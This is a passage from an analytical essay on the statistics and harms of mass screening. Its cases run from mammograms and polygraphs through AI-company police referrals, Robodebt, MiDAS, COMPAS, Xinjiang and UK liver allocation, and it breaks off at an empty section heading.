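Less extreme values of B are worse for unusual people. Suppose a harmless hobby is twice as common among future attackers as among other people. If 1 person in 10,000 is a future attacker, a hobbyist has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being one. With a threshold of 1 in 7,500, the maximiser flags every hobbyist and nobody else, even though about 4,999 in every 5,000 of them are harmless. The formula has no term for oddity, but with a threshold this low, a weak statistical link between an unusual trait and a catastrophe is enough to get someone flagged. Although the harmless hobbyists are wrongly flagged, the calculation correctly includes the harm to them, and the expected benefit to everyone else outweighs it.

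The threshold also depends on what a flag leads to. If B is 10,000, a phone call that does 1 unit of harm to a harmless person is worth making when p is above about 1 in 10,000, while an arrest that does 1,000 units of harm requires a p of at least 1 in 11. Someone who uses one threshold for both will make too few calls or arrest too many people.

### Costs that nobody enters

Suppose the government in the example puts B at 200 and C at 1. Screening then looks worthwhile, with benefits of 19,800 against costs of 9,999. If the true cost of a false flag is 5, the costs come to 49,995 and the programme does more harm than good. The threshold should have been 2.4 per cent instead of 0.5, and the government would then not have acted on any of these flags. A better objective would not fix this error, because the government mismeasured the cost of a false flag.

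The harms of screening are easy to overlook because many fall on people the screening agency never meets again, or never meets at all. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, mentions skilled employees who leave an organisation because a test cast suspicion on them, or because they feared one would. A different National Research Council committee, in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), worried that collecting and analysing personal data could let a government inappropriately influence how people behave, which would harm even people it never flags. Solove (2008), in *Data Mining and the Security-Liberty Debate*, describes an "age of balancing" in which most people accept that liberty must be weighed against security, and objects that the weighing goes systematically wrong.

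B can be wrong too. It should be the benefit of flagging a case, which is smaller than the benefit of preventing an attack if the agency can't follow up on every flag. An agency that could investigate only 1,000 of the 10,098 flagged people, chosen at random, would find about ten of the 99 attackers.

### Mammograms

Medicine has the longest record of mass screening, and its false alarms accumulate because people are screened repeatedly. In a study published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998, Joann Elmore and colleagues followed 2,400 women in a US health plan for ten years. They counted a mammogram as a false positive if it raised a suspicion of cancer or led to a recommendation for further tests, but no doctor diagnosed breast cancer within a year. The women had a median of four mammograms each, and 23.8 per cent had at least one false positive. Elmore and colleagues estimated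 that 49.1 per cent would have at least one after ten mammograms. A false-alarm rate of 6.5 per cent per mammogram is enough to produce this, since 1 − 0.935¹⁰ is about 0.49.

False positives from mammograms and physical examinations together led to 188 biopsies and one hospital admission, and following them up added $33 to every $100 spent on screening. The burden was modest for most of the women, who needed only an extra appointment or another image.

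In 2012 an independent UK panel led by Michael Marmot reviewed the randomised trials of breast cancer screening. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to regular screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer. Screening would also find 129 cancers that would never have caused any trouble, and most of those women would have treatment they didn't need. Those cancers are real, so a calculation that counts only false positives would miss them. People disagree about whether this is a good trade, but they have trials to argue from, and each woman can decide whether to be screened.

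### Polygraphs and the search for terrorists

Security screening has neither advantage. The polygraph committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. The committee considered this more accurate than anyone could expect a real polygraph to be.

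| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everybody without a test would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches six more spies and casts suspicion on 1,559 more loyal employees, so it is worth doing only if the good of catching a spy is at least about 260 times the harm of suspecting a loyal employee. That may well be true for a spy with nuclear secrets, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out the polygraph.

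Doctors can follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council's committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph and concluded that a failed test should at most trigger a detailed investigation. It also noted evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to the questions as a liar would. The evidence on accuracy was poor. All 57 studies the committee used concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and it expected real screening to be less accurate. Polygraphs may still deter spies or prompt confessions, but that depends on people believing in the test.

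The National Research Council's 2008 committee examined computer searches of phone, travel and financial records for signs of terrorism. It called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", and expected significant rates of false positives even in well-run programmes. It found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use. The same techniques often work well against commercial fraud because, the committee explained, fraud detection uses highly structured data and improves through constant use. A bank sees thousands of confirmed frauds and can adjust its model after each one. Terrorist attacks are too few to learn from in this way, and terrorists try harder to hide.

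Some people thought this kind of criticism went too far. In 2007, K. A. Taipale told the US Senate that counter-terrorism needed predictive tools, and responded to a study that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had publicized with the claim that data mining "Doesn't Catch Terrorists". Taipale (2007) argued that technical features such as tamper-proof audit records could keep familiar forms of oversight working. Audits can show who searched for what and why, but they don't make the flags more accurate, so they address the worry about abuse better than the worry about false alarms.

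Current language models can, up to a point, read a long conversation and judge whether the writer was joking, which the tools of 2008 could not do. This should raise specificity, but the models still have few real attacks to learn from.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest argument for screening whole populations in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that some future technology might let one person destroy a city, or much of civilisation, with materials anyone can buy. A few people would use it even if it killed them. Persuading most of them not to would achieve little, because the rest could still cause that destruction. Bostrom also doubts that governments could reliably stop every dangerous technology from being invented. That leaves stopping people in the act, which requires knowing what everyone is doing.

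Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what this might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation through the tag or send someone to investigate.

The design is better than a single test because most false alarms would end with a conversation, but it still depends on the software flagging harmless people extremely rarely. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 8 billion people each day, officers would have 80 million harmless people to call every day. If it wrongly flagged one in a million, they would have 8,000, and a person who lived for 80 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of ever getting a mistaken call. An occasional mistaken call would be a small burden to accept for preventing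 the end of civilisation, but the constant recording would be a much larger burden on everybody.

No one knows how to build software that accurate for an event that has never happened. Developers could not train it on past cases or check what it missed, and people planning an attack would try to look ordinary. The 2008 committee gave these reasons for doubting much more modest programmes.

Another criticism concerns the size of B. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Émile Torres listed the surveillance proposal among the dangerous conclusions people reach when they weigh the whole future of humanity against the interests of people alive now. If B is large enough, the threshold C/B is close to zero for any ordinary C, so no amount of harm to harmless people could count against the system.

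Bostrom acknowledges that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of living. I think this concession is important to the argument, because if a permanent tyranny would be about as bad as the catastrophe, a loss the size of B appears on both sides and roughly cancels out. The comparison then depends on whether surveillance lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny, and nobody has good evidence about the size of either effect. Bostrom presents the vulnerable world as a reason in favour of surveillance rather than a complete case for it.

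### When AI companies call the police

AI companies already run a smaller system of this kind. After news coverage of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers could report users to the police if they judged them an imminent threat to others, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stages. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context and can dismiss them, ban the user or pass the case on. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Users can appeal bans.

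A missed case has put OpenAI under pressure to refer more users to the police. In June 2025 its software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. After a human reviewed the account, the company banned the user but did not call the police. Canadian police allege that Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge the following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI at first defended its decision and warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). Within weeks of the shooting, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had already been revising its referral rules for several months and had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means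 and a time to be referred, and O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised that OpenAI would keep working on the criteria and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

Lowering the threshold may be right, since such a shooting makes B very large. But a missed killer makes the front page, while someone who gets an unnecessary visit from the police rarely tells a reporter, so public pressure will tend to lower the threshold even if it is already too low.

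OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not break the total down by country or type of threat, compare it with earlier quarters or disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter, so the company referred roughly one in a million of them, or fewer. That is very selective, but we can't tell from that rate how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including account bans or referral counts by country.

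Even complete figures might not show how many referrals prevented violence. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI links to the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If someone does nothing violent after the police intervene, the outcome looks the same whether the referral prevented a crime or the person was never going to commit one. A biopsy usually shows whether a woman has cancer, but no comparable test shows whether someone would have committed a crime.

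Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives more figures but no count of police referrals. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 per cent of appeals and 0.1 per cent of bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the bans cover many kinds of violation and most banned users never appealed.

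Two of Anthropic's referrals became public in 2026. In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and by early September nobody had arrested or charged him. Some weeks later deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home. She had allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. According to the sheriff, she said that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, does not think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but complains that the company has not published the threshold it applied. That complaint seems fair, because people who write violent fiction, make dark jokes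 or vent their anger in private cannot know how close they are to that threshold.

OpenAI is also adding milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Losing a chat is far less serious for a harmless user than a visit from armed officers, so a much lower threshold for ending a chat is defensible.

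### What staged tests can and cannot fix

The best defence of screening is that a flag doesn't have to be a verdict. Suppose the government in the first example gives everyone it flags a second test, as accurate as the first, and then gives a third to those who fail again. If the tests' errors are independent, the results are:

| After | Cases still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | PPV |
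|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Second test | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Third test | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Two more tests clear almost all the harmless people and miss only two more attackers. If the first test is cheap and nothing happens to people until they have failed all three, it is not a serious problem that only 1 per cent of the people flagged by the first test are attackers.

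Better classifiers also help. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse. The company estimated that it would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagging 52 images instead of 100 for the same number of finds nearly doubles the predictive value. At fal, one of the companies that tried the tool, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The numbers are large, with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page recording 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. Screening works better for this problem than for threats of violence, because a reviewer can check the image, which is itself the evidence, whereas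 a threat is only a clue to what someone may do later.

The independence of the tests is a big assumption. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 harmless people failed the first test because of some lasting trait, such as a blunt way of writing or a nervous manner, and the second test reacts to it too. The second test then clears 99 per cent of the others but none of these 1,000. About 1,090 harmless people remain, the predictive value is 8 per cent instead of 49.5, and more than nine in ten of the remaining false alarms concern people with the trait. A third test of the same kind would clear nearly all the other harmless people but still flag these. Staged screening therefore helps harmless people who resemble the cases less than it helps those who failed by chance. They need a second stage that uses different evidence, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. A reviewer who rereads the same messages may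 be misled by the same turn of phrase, and might learn more by asking the user what they meant.

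## Who has borne the errors of automated screening?

Until 2015, Australia's welfare agency looked for overpaid benefits in two stages. Software compared people's reported earnings with the tax office's records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff then investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most suspicious, and could demand pay records from employers. The scheme later known as Robodebt dropped most of the second stage. The agency stopped asking employers for pay records and planned about 783,000 checks in one year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*.

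### Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax data gave totals for much longer periods. Robodebt divided a year's pay evenly among the 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the earnings someone had reported, the agency asked that person to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes.

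A hypothetical casual fruit packer, single and without children, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December. The packer has no work from January to June but stays on the employer's books, so the tax record covers the whole year. The packer claims the unemployment payment, Newstart, for those 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* lists the full payment in late 2016 as A$528.70 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

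| January to June | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$522.60 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$528.70 | A$6.10 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,873.10 | A$79.30 |

The packer has received the right amount, but the calculation shows a debt of A$6,793.80. A 10 per cent recovery fee, which the system at first added automatically if someone didn't reply, raises the debt to about A$7,473.

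Glenn found that averaging can also work in a recipient's favour. Someone on benefits who earns nothing one fortnight and A$208 the next should lose A$52 of benefit, but averaging treats them as earning A$104 each fortnight, so they lose nothing. The error usually went against people who claimed for only part of a year, though. People claim when they are earning little, so their average over the year is higher than their earnings while on benefits.

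The people harmed by Robodebt were not outliers among welfare recipients. The scheme treated a steady wage as normal, but hardly any recipients had one. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official payment records for the Royal Commission on the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy that only about 5 per cent of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. Among young people on benefits, the figure was less than 3 per cent.

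Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The scheme continued until November 2019, although the government had legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method.

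The scheme lasted so long partly because an official inquiry had cleared it. In 2017 Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the agency. About 20 per cent of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the manual process. This was weak evidence of accuracy, because the manual process had picked the most suspicious discrepancies, and a scheme that checked far more of them should have found a smaller share of real debts. The scheme also counted people as debtors if they couldn't find old payslips. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the inquiry and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

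The government refunded or cancelled the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants to share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

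### Michigan's fraud computer

Michigan made a similar mistake by averaging pay over quarters of a year. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system to find fraud and impose penalties. Suppose a welder earns US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other nine. Averaged over the quarter, the pay is US$400 a week, which the welder seems to have hidden in every week of the claim. MiDAS could treat that as fraud, and the penalty could be four times the overpayment.

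MiDAS decided many of these cases without any human involvement until August 2015, and went back as far as 2007, Government Technology reported. A first, partial review found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figure was lower. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed:

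| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals. MiDAS had treated a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty, but the agency said that most of the people whose cases were reversed had still received money they weren't entitled to, without intending to commit fraud.

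Human involvement seems to have helped, although the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators still let through many false accusations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), points to a likely reason. In 72 per cent of the reversed cases that had involved staff, the agency had averaged wages across a quarter. Investigators who accept such averages are unlikely to catch the errors they cause.

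The agency refunded more than US$20.8 million and now leaves fraud decisions to trained staff. In 2022 the state also agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for errors and fraud. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. Parents without Dutch nationality could therefore come under suspicion for a trait that had no bearing on whether their claims were correct.

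Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the rules, a parent who received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove a contribution of €200 might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges.

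Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021. It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency, and the repayment rule turned small errors into ruinous debts.

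### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model scored new welfare applications and sent those above a threshold to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups equally. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, but leaving out gender, age and nationality.

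Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an outside audit of the model. In these figures for the first version, a "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Sound but flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Sound but flagged, as a share of sound applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
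| Sound, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The results in the first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and those in the last row are worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted groups to share the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and sound ones counted for more. On test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked for, widened.

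In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. The city stopped the pilot that November. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still describes it as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost every sensitive trait, and lists its status as "out of use".

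Some of the reversal may have been chance. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If equal numbers of men and women had applied and the model wrongly flagged 200 people, about 110 would be women and 90 men. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser who opposed the project, argued that balancing migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias is harder to tell from chance in these smaller groups, and hardest for a rare individual, who is in a group of one.

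Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual, and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process it knew was biased.

### COMPAS and the impossibility results

The conflicting results in Amsterdam's figures have the same cause as the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. "Flagged" here means COMPAS rated the person medium or high risk.

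| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that the screening tool COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk, which could keep them in jail. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score indicated a similar risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

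Both descriptions are accurate. In 2016 and 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a test flags 60 per cent of future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. If half of the first group will reoffend, the test correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of the second group will reoffend, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who will not, a rate of 27 per cent.

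In the notation used for Bayes' rule, with base rate π and sensitivity s,

false positive rate = s × π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If s and PPV are the same in both groups but π is not, the false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg and colleagues' version covers calibrated scores, where 70 per cent of the people who receive a score of 70 per cent will reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, such scores cannot also have the same average in both groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not. The theorems only rule out closing every gap at once, and a more accurate model can narrow all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it says that reducing one kind of unfairness will always increase another.

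Equal false positive rates are a flawed standard, because each group's rate depends on who else is in the group. ProPublica's data contain 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, of whom COMPAS flagged 805. If the police had arrested another 1,795 Black people for trivial offences, and none had reoffended or been flagged, the false positive rate would have fallen from 45 to 22 per cent, slightly below the rate for white defendants, without making the 805 any better off. Equalising the rates in practice would mean setting a different threshold for each race. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 that doing this in Broward County, while detaining the same number of people, would increase violent crime by about 7 per cent.

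A score can be perfectly calibrated between groups while ignoring every difference between individuals within them, for example by giving every Black defendant a 51 per cent risk and every white defendant 39 per cent. These base rates are also doubtful, because they count new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups is a measurement error that calibration preserves.

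COMPAS remained in use after the dispute. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, provided they saw written warnings about its limits and did not rely on the scores alone.

People asked to make the same predictions make similar errors. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants, without mentioning race. The volunteers' majority predictions were right 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the volunteers wrongly predicted that 37 per cent of Black defendants and 27 per cent of white defendants would. Judges may not do better. Another 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of people New York City jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime, which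 in that study mainly meant missed court dates. The same algorithm could have reduced racial disparities. These results come from a simulation, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### Patients whose care had cost too little

Screening can also fail people by missing them. Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at one large hospital. The product predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores.

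Cost is a convenient stand-in for need because insurers already record it, and very sick people usually cost a lot. But two people with equally bad diabetes can have very different bills if one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work. Black patients cost about US$1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But at the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the share of referred patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

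Doctors could also enrol patients whom the software had ranked lower, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. The researchers and the manufacturer achieved much more by changing the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess of untreated need among Black patients by 84 per cent in a national dataset.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, soon after the study appeared. In 2021 the researchers published a guide to finding the same mistake in other tools. They recommend comparing what a score predicts with what its users want to know. A 2024 US health department rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

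### Xinjiang: lawful behaviour as a warning sign

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used a system that treated unusual but lawful conduct as suspicious. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects information about residents, most of whom belong to Muslim minorities, and sends officers to investigate some of them. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app with the help of a security company. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), lists 36 types of people the app flagged. They included people who seldom socialised with their neighbours, often avoided using the front door, or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also prompted officers to investigate homes that used unusually large amounts of electricity.

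A flag could lead to detention. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged, and concluded that the police had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman's entry cited four calls from a foreign number, which Human Rights Watch rang and found to be her sister's.

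China's government says that its policies in Xinjiang prevent terrorism and that the camps were vocational training centres. Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the central software, so it could not establish how the platform combined its data or how much discretion officers had. But the listed behaviours do not suggest a careful estimate of the risk of violence. Some, such as praying or avoiding the neighbours, were things the authorities wanted to change.

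### Which harms came from the objective?

Most of these systems were designed to increase a total narrower than welfare, such as money recovered or errors found, which left out the harm a false accusation does to the person accused. None maximised aggregate welfare in the sense of W = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

| Case | What the system pursued | Main sources of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Overpayments recovered | Bad proxy, unlawful method, officials who misled others |
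| MiDAS | Fraud detected | Bad proxy, and discrepancies treated as dishonesty |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Incorrect claims detected | Harsh law, and nationality as a sign of risk |
| Smart Check | Better-targeted investigations | Doubtful training labels, different base rates |
| COMPAS | Accurate prediction of reoffending | Different base rates, arrests as a proxy for crime |
| Extra care for patients | Accurate prediction of cost | Bad proxy |
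| Xinjiang platform | Political and religious control | Intent |

A true welfare total would have counted against Robodebt. The fruit packer's A$6,794 was worth more to the packer than to the treasury, and the debts also caused great distress. Nor did the scheme save money. Besides refunding what it had collected, the government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021 and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more under the second, including legal and administrative costs. Critics of aggregate objectives could reply that a target expressed as a total encouraged the agency to replace 20,000 careful checks with 783,000 cheap ones. That seems a fair criticism of the target, but it is not evidence against counting everybody's welfare.

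Where a bad proxy caused the harm, correct data removes it. Using fortnightly payslips cancels the packer's debt, and ranking patients by illness moves sicker patients up the list. But even if every arrest record used by COMPAS were accurate, a calibrated but imperfect score would still produce different error rates for groups with different base rates. The group with the higher base rate suffers more false alarms, whatever its size, and in the Broward data that group was also the majority.

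More accurate data would not have protected people in Xinjiang. The platform may have correctly identified who avoided using the front door and who gave money to the mosque. Such a system comes close to the objective W − λΣdᵢ, which penalizes distance from a norm, so better measurement would only help it find more of the people it was designed to target.

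## What happened when an algorithm was told to maximise life-years?

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme comes much closer to maximising welfare than a fraud detector, because it counts time alive, which almost every patient wants. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the scheme in March 2018. Before then, it offered each liver to a transplant centre near the donor, and doctors there chose a patient mainly by need. The new scheme ranks patients across the country by how much longer each is likely to live with the liver than without one. Allen, Taylor and colleagues write in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that it is the first scheme they know of to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

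The objective came from a working group set up in 2013. It had to find the rule with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The options included ranking patients by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), utility (how long they would live with one) and benefit (the difference between the two). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years.

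### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score in three steps for each adult with a compatible blood group and weight. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

First, the software predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant. It starts from a baseline curve, S₀(t), which gives a reference patient's chance of being alive after t days, and adjusts it for the patient's own characteristics:

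S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact such as age or a blood result, and each β is the effect of that fact on the risk of death, estimated from past patients. The area under the curve over five years, or 1,826 days, is the number of those days the patient can expect to be alive. This number is called M1. Second, a similar model predicts the patient's survival over five years with this particular liver, which gives M2. Third, the software subtracts one from the other:

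Transplant Benefit Score = M2 − M1

Suppose a patient would live exactly two years without a transplant. With one, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the operation and a 90 per cent chance of living at least five years. M1 is 730 days, M2 is 0.9 × 1,826 = 1,643 days, and the score is 913. The score would still be 913 if a successful transplant would give the patient another 30 years.

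The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the offer goes to the next patient on the list. The score is used only for livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria, and the most urgent patients get priority over the ranking. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a nearby centre, which picks the recipient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), 2,389 of the UK's 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first 90 months, or about 36%, went to someone named through the ranking.

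### Fewer deaths, longer waits

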